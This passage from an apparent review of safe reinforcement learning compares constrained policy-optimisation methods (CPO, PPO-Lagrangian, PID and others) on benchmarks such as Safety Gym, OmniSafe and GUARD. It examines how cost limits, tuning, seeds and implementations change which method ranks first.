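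CSPO met the cost limit on every task, and on the navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. Some margins were small. On Point Goal, APPO earned 23.1 within the limit, and its confidence interval overlaps CSPO's. On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO, FOCOPS and PID earned over 2,700 within the limit, compared with CSPO's 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A version that sets α automatically from the size of the violation controlled cost about as well but did not consistently earn a higher return.

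The clearest gain over PPO-Lagrangian is faster recovery from violations. On Point Goal, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds to return to the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant, the averages were 5.2 and 14.0. APPO averaged 4.1 rounds on Point Goal and 4.6 on Ant, and it recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah.

APPO differs from CSPO in when its penalty starts and how its multiplier changes, as well as in not dividing by the squared gradient. Comparing CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian and APPO therefore does not isolate the benefit of that division, although Belouadah and colleagues say it does. Running CSPO without the division would be a cleaner test. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On Point Button, CSPO averaged 104 violations per run and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 83.

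## The methods compared on the same tasks

Developers of a new algorithm usually choose the tasks, baselines and settings for testing it. Gronauer (2022) objects in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* that most work on safety uses environments researchers created themselves, which makes new methods hard to assess. Shared benchmarks limit some of these choices. Neither primal nor primal-dual methods win consistently on these benchmarks, and the ranking of individual methods changes with the cost limit, the implementation and the way results are averaged.

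### The tasks and the limit of 25

The most widely used suite began as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). Its three robots (a point, a car and the four-legged Doggo) have three tasks, which are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. A robot incurs cost when it enters a hazardous area or touches an obstacle. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt these tasks on a maintained simulator and added more robots, the Circle task and the speed-limited running tasks. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the difficulty level.

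Most studies set the cost limit at 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, the robot may be unsafe for 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. This limit is stricter on some tasks than on others. In OmniSafe's benchmark, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 56 on PointGoal1, 374 on CarButton1 and 958 on the speed-limited Ant. Meeting the limit therefore requires cutting PPO's cost by 55%, 93% and 97%, respectively.

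How much a method reduces safety cost does not predict how much reward it loses. PPO-Lagrangian kept about 55% of PPO's return on Ant but only 2% on CarButton1, where its cost was still twice the limit. A running robot can lower its cost by slowing down, whereas a car among obstacles has to learn to steer around them.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most comparisons use the return and cost of the final policy. Gronauer's ranking rule, similar to the one Ray and colleagues used for Safety Gym, places any method that meets the cost limit above any that does not, and ranks the methods that meet it by return. With a limit of 25, a method with a cost of 24.9 therefore ranks above one with a cost of 25.1 and twice the return.

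Final cost is enough for training in a simulator, but OpenAI built Safety Gym to measure safety during learning. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes another measure for this purpose, the average cost over all of training. A limit of 25 per episode corresponds to an average of 0.025 per step. Like weak regret, this measure lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones.

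The final policy can be tested with or without exploration noise. Gronauer tests without it, so the robot always takes the average action of its policy. In the two-action example, a policy with p = 0.4 would always choose "slow" in a similar test and record no cost and no reward. Gronauer avoids most of this mismatch between training and testing by reducing the noise towards zero during training.

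### Why Safety Gym reversed the 2017 result

In 2017 experiments, CPO controlled cost better than a method with a stored multiplier. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite on Safety Gym. CPO kept its reward high but exceeded the cost limit, while the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO enforced the limit more reliably but earned less reward.

Ji and colleagues later ran OpenAI's original code on Safety-Gymnasium's versions of four navigation tasks, and the methods ranked in the same order. Each cell gives the return as a share of unconstrained PPO's, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

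| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.34, 3.65 | 0.02, 0.78 | 0.02, 0.67 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.94, 2.49 | 0.72, 1.04 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| PointButton1 | 0.70, 3.01 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.17, 0.96 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.81, 1.99 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.66, 0.77 |

CPO ranks last on every task although it earned the most. There is little to choose between the two Lagrangian methods.

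The reversal happened partly because the Safety Gym version of CPO left out cost shaping, which had given the 2017 version a safety margin. Gronauer points to exploration noise as another cause. Ray and colleagues kept the noise constant, and CPO exceeded the cost limit. When Gronauer steadily reduced the noise during training, CPO's average final cost was within the limit on 13 of his 16 tasks, without cost shaping.

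CPO still earned less than TRPO-Lagrangian, which also met the limit on 13 tasks and outperformed CPO, PCPO and another multiplier method, PDO, on 10 of the 16. On the car's Circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 76% of unconstrained TRPO's return, while CPO kept 34%. Gronauer searched nine settings for each algorithm, but the largest trust region he tried for CPO was a tenth of the largest for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's steps were therefore at most about a third as long, which may explain some of the gap.

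His results also support the 2017 finding in one respect. On the four Run tasks, robots exceed the limit within a few updates. CPO finished within about 5% of the limit on all four, while PDO, which he modelled on the 2017 baseline, finished at 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three. Achiam and colleagues' baseline had failed in similar conditions.

### Both families on Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, and OmniSafe reports a similar comparison on eight navigation and six speed-limited tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average final cost was at most 25. "Won" is the number of tasks on which the method had the highest return among those within the limit.

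| Method | Stored multiplier | Ji: within limit (of 20) | Ji: won (of 20) | OmniSafe: navigation (of 8) | OmniSafe: speed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 14 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| RCPO | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| PID with PPO | Yes | 9 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Yes | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| CUP | Yes | 11 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CPO | No | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
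| PCPO | No | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| P3O | No | – | – | 0 | 4 |

On the speed-limited tasks, the choice of method hardly affects whether the final policy is safe. Ji and colleagues' results show policies meeting the limit in 44 of 48 cases, so their statement that every algorithm met it is roughly right. The largest violation was by TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, at 2.4 times the limit.

The methods differ more on the 20 navigation tasks, and none won more than four of them. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 tasks, but on seven of those it earned less than 15% of unconstrained PPO's return, so its robot was often safe because it did little. CPO met the limit on fewer tasks but won three, and it kept at least 30% of PPO's return on each of those three.

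Unconstrained PPO's return is a poor baseline on PointPush1, where RCPO met the cost limit and still got 5.3 times that return. No constrained policy can beat the best unconstrained one, so PPO must have been far from optimal on that task. The two benchmarks are also not independent evidence, since Ji is the first author of both libraries' papers.

OmniSafe also reports results for another method that stores no multiplier and instead ends an episode once it has used up its cost budget. Versions built on PPO and TRPO met the limit on all 14 tasks. On six of the eight navigation tasks, the TRPO version also earned more reward than every method in the table. Its cost was exactly 25.00 with no spread on five tasks, which suggests that episodes ended at the limit in testing too. If so, the cost could not have been higher whatever the policy did. The rule is sensible for a robot that can safely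 stop at any moment, but not for a drone, which can't.

### How much cost fluctuates during training

A method's final cost does not show how its cost varied during training. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the cost of every training episode on four tasks with five seeds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian pursued the highest rewards, but their costs fluctuated widely, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, but its costs were steadier and exceeded the limit less often. The same was true of PCPO relative to CPO. Among the multiplier methods, PID control markedly reduced the worst violations.

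Ji and colleagues saw similar patterns. During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above the limit more often than CPO's, and also far below it more often. The lag in PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier would explain the difference.

OmniSafe's plots understate the extremes, however, because they omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Its final results also only partly support the praise for P3O. P3O's average cost exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, ranging from 28.5 to 85.9. On PointGoal1, it earned a reward of 1.6, compared with 13.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. "Slightly less reward" does fit some of the speed-limited tasks, such as Humanoid, where P3O earned 4% less. The case study does not name its four tasks, so its conclusion may not apply to navigation.

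### A limit of zero and other kinds of task

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built every algorithm on TRPO with the same network, so differences between results come mainly from the safety mechanism. Their 72 test settings include drones, robot arms and obstacles that chase the robot. They set the target cost to zero, and CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods all struggled to reach it.

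On a sample of these settings, the group they call Lagrangian was the safest, at some loss of reward. CPO and PCPO kept returns close to unconstrained TRPO's but became less safe with more complex robots. Methods that correct each action separately worked only on simple robots. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues describe these action-correcting methods as better at reducing cost than the others.)

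A cost limit of zero favours some designs before training begins. A stored multiplier can only rise at this limit, so the agent becomes more cautious for as long as any violation remains. IPO is at a disadvantage because its barrier is defined only for costs below the limit, and no policy can have a cost below zero. Zhao and colleagues place IPO in the Lagrangian group and rate it the worst of that group on both reward and safety. This result is expected at a limit of zero and is weak evidence about how IPO performs at a limit of 25.

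When Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with ones that pursue the agent, most algorithms' costs fell as a share of TRPO's. They interpreted this as resilience to harder constraints, but TRPO's cost rose significantly, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer violations.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compares the methods on operations research problems. TRPO-Lagrangian had the best overall balance of reward and violations. FOCOPS performed best in two environments but met the constraints less often. Lagrangian methods that reuse old data were less consistent than these two.

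### Return-cost frontiers

A result at one limit gives only one point on a curve, so Spoor and colleagues set out to measure the whole curve. Their study, first released in October 2025 and revised and retitled in March 2026, used four navigation tasks with the point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) and four speed-limited tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant).

For each task, they trained PPO at 25 fixed multipliers and plotted average return against average cost. The upper edge of the plot is the return-cost frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both measures. They then trained three more versions at each of two cost limits: one with a fixed multiplier read off the curve for that limit, one with the ordinary gradient update and one with a PID update. With ten seeds per configuration, this came to 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

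The shape of the frontier differs by task. On PointCircle1, return falls steeply as the cost limit drops below about 20, but raising the limit above that adds little return. On PointButton1, the trade-off is nearly linear. Hopper's curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again.

The best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so the true frontier never steepens as the limit loosens. Hopper's curve has a second steep stretch, so either some of the policies in the middle fall short of the best available or smoothing has distorted the curve. Frontiers measured this way show the returns PPO achieved, which may be lower than the best possible. A sweep of fixed multipliers can also miss points on the frontier, as it would miss p = 0.4 in the two-action example.

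The multipliers that Spoor and colleagues selected ranged from 0.07, for Hopper at a limit of 400, to 7.95, for PointButton1 at a limit of 10. They had rescaled the gradients to make multipliers comparable across tasks, so this hundredfold range is good evidence that no single default weight works for all tasks.

The next table lists the winner at each cost limit, followed by its return and cost. As in Gronauer's rule, a method can win only if its average cost is within the limit.

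| Task | Limits | Best at the stricter limit | Best at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10, 25 | Fixed (43.4, 3.9) | PID (46.1, 23.4) |
| PointGoal1 | 10, 25 | Gradient (6.6, 9.1) | None |
| PointButton1 | 10, 25 | Gradient (0.5, 7.8) | PID (5.4, 24.9) |
| PointPush1 | 10, 25 | Gradient (0.6, 8.9) | PID (5.5, 20.4) |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | Gradient (1683, 24.5) | PID (1713, 347) |
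| Walker2d | 25, 400 | Gradient (3128, 22.6) | Gradient (3400, 382) |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | PID (2965, 16.8) | Fixed (4089, 284) |
| Ant | 25, 400 | PID (3332, 18.6) | Gradient (2727, 323) |

Walker2d is the only task on which the same method wins at both limits. On Ant, the gradient rule's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 when the limit rose from 25 to 400, and PID's fell from 3,332 to 2,204. Any policy that is feasible at 25 is also feasible at 400, so loosening the limit should never reduce the best return. Differences of that size must come from training rather than the constraint.

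Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more cost limits, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest limits of 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 50 and 150 for PointButton1. They do not suggest the customary limit of 25 for any task.

### PointGoal1 at two limits

PointGoal1 shows how a ranking can turn on the limit. These are the averages over ten seeds, with return first and cost second.

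| Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.80, 8.49 | 6.62, 9.06 | 22.34, 27.47 |
| 25 | 23.80, 25.48 | 22.83, 25.52 | 24.73, 30.84 |

With a cost limit of 10, PID achieved more than three times the return of the gradient rule, but its cost was nearly three times the limit. Neither policy is better on both measures. PID comes first on return alone, while the gradient update comes first under the ranking rule.

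All three methods had an average cost above the limit of 25, two of them by about 0.5. If the same three policies were judged against a limit of 26, the fixed multiplier would rank first with a return of 23.80. At a limit of 31, all three would pass and PID would rank first.

PID probably failed at the stricter limit because of its settings. Spoor and colleagues tested one configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. PID's λ started at 1, while the fixed multiplier for a limit of 10 was 4.67. Over a run's 1,750 rounds, the integral term could raise λ to 4.67 only if the excess cost averaged 21. The excess was still 17.5 at the end. The gradient rule's learning rate was 0.035, 350 times the integral gain.

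The proportional term contributed almost nothing, adding less than 0.002 to λ when the cost exceeded its limit by 17.5, so the comparison is mostly between a fast integral update and a slow one. The nonzero proportional gains in Stooke and colleagues' experiments were much larger, at 0.25 and 1. Spoor and colleagues call their setting the most common in practice and acknowledge that a broader search would be more informative.

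### Seeds, tuning and averaging

Most benchmarks use fewer than ten seeds, but even ten leave some rankings uncertain. At the limit of 10, the gradient rule's cost was 9.06, with a standard deviation of 2.46 between seeds. If those costs are roughly normally distributed, about a third of runs end above the limit. On HalfCheetah at 400, the fixed multiplier beat PID by 723, but its standard deviation was 1,972, so ten more seeds could easily reverse the order.

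A few failed runs can also dominate an average. On Ant at a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier's mean return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, though most of its runs may have been good. The gradient rule's mean return was 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23.

Tuning matters at least as much as the choice of method. Gronauer found no setting that consistently satisfied the cost limit on all his tasks, and he recommends comparing algorithms over a grid of settings. Switching the optimiser for the multiplier λ from plain gradient steps to Adam made TRPO-Lagrangian oscillate more but helped PDO. *SHAPO* (2026) reports that changing only the multiplier's starting value shifts a PID method's balance between return and cost. Grid search also introduces bias, because choosing the best of nine settings by measured cost favours lucky runs.

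Switching implementations of the same algorithm can change the result more than switching algorithms. On CarButton1, Ji and colleagues measured FOCOPS's safety cost at 6.0 times the limit with its original code and 1.2 times with their own. On Humanoid, CPO's return was 5% of PPO's with OpenAI's code and 71% with Ji and colleagues' code.

Results also depend on the length of training and the choice of what to average. Spoor and colleagues and OmniSafe's developers both ran PPO-Lagrangian from the OmniSafe library on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25. Their average costs were almost equal, at 25.5 and 25.8, but Spoor and colleagues got a return of 22.8, while OmniSafe's developers got 13.0. Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps instead of 10 million and rescaled the gradients. PID ranked below PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe's results, with a return of 8.4, but above it in Spoor and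 colleagues' results, with 24.7.

Spoor and colleagues averaged results over the last 5% of training, about 88 rounds, which suits multiplier methods whose costs still oscillate. In the two-action example, the oscillating policy's average cost over such a period would be close to the limit, but the last policy alone could have any cost from zero to twice the limit.

Changing the limit does not always move a method along its frontier. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a version of PPO-Lagrangian on a racing task at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the violation grew as the limit tightened. The test used one seed and a million steps. If λ had too little time to affect the policy, the cost would have been about the same at every limit, and the violation would have grown because the limit was lower.
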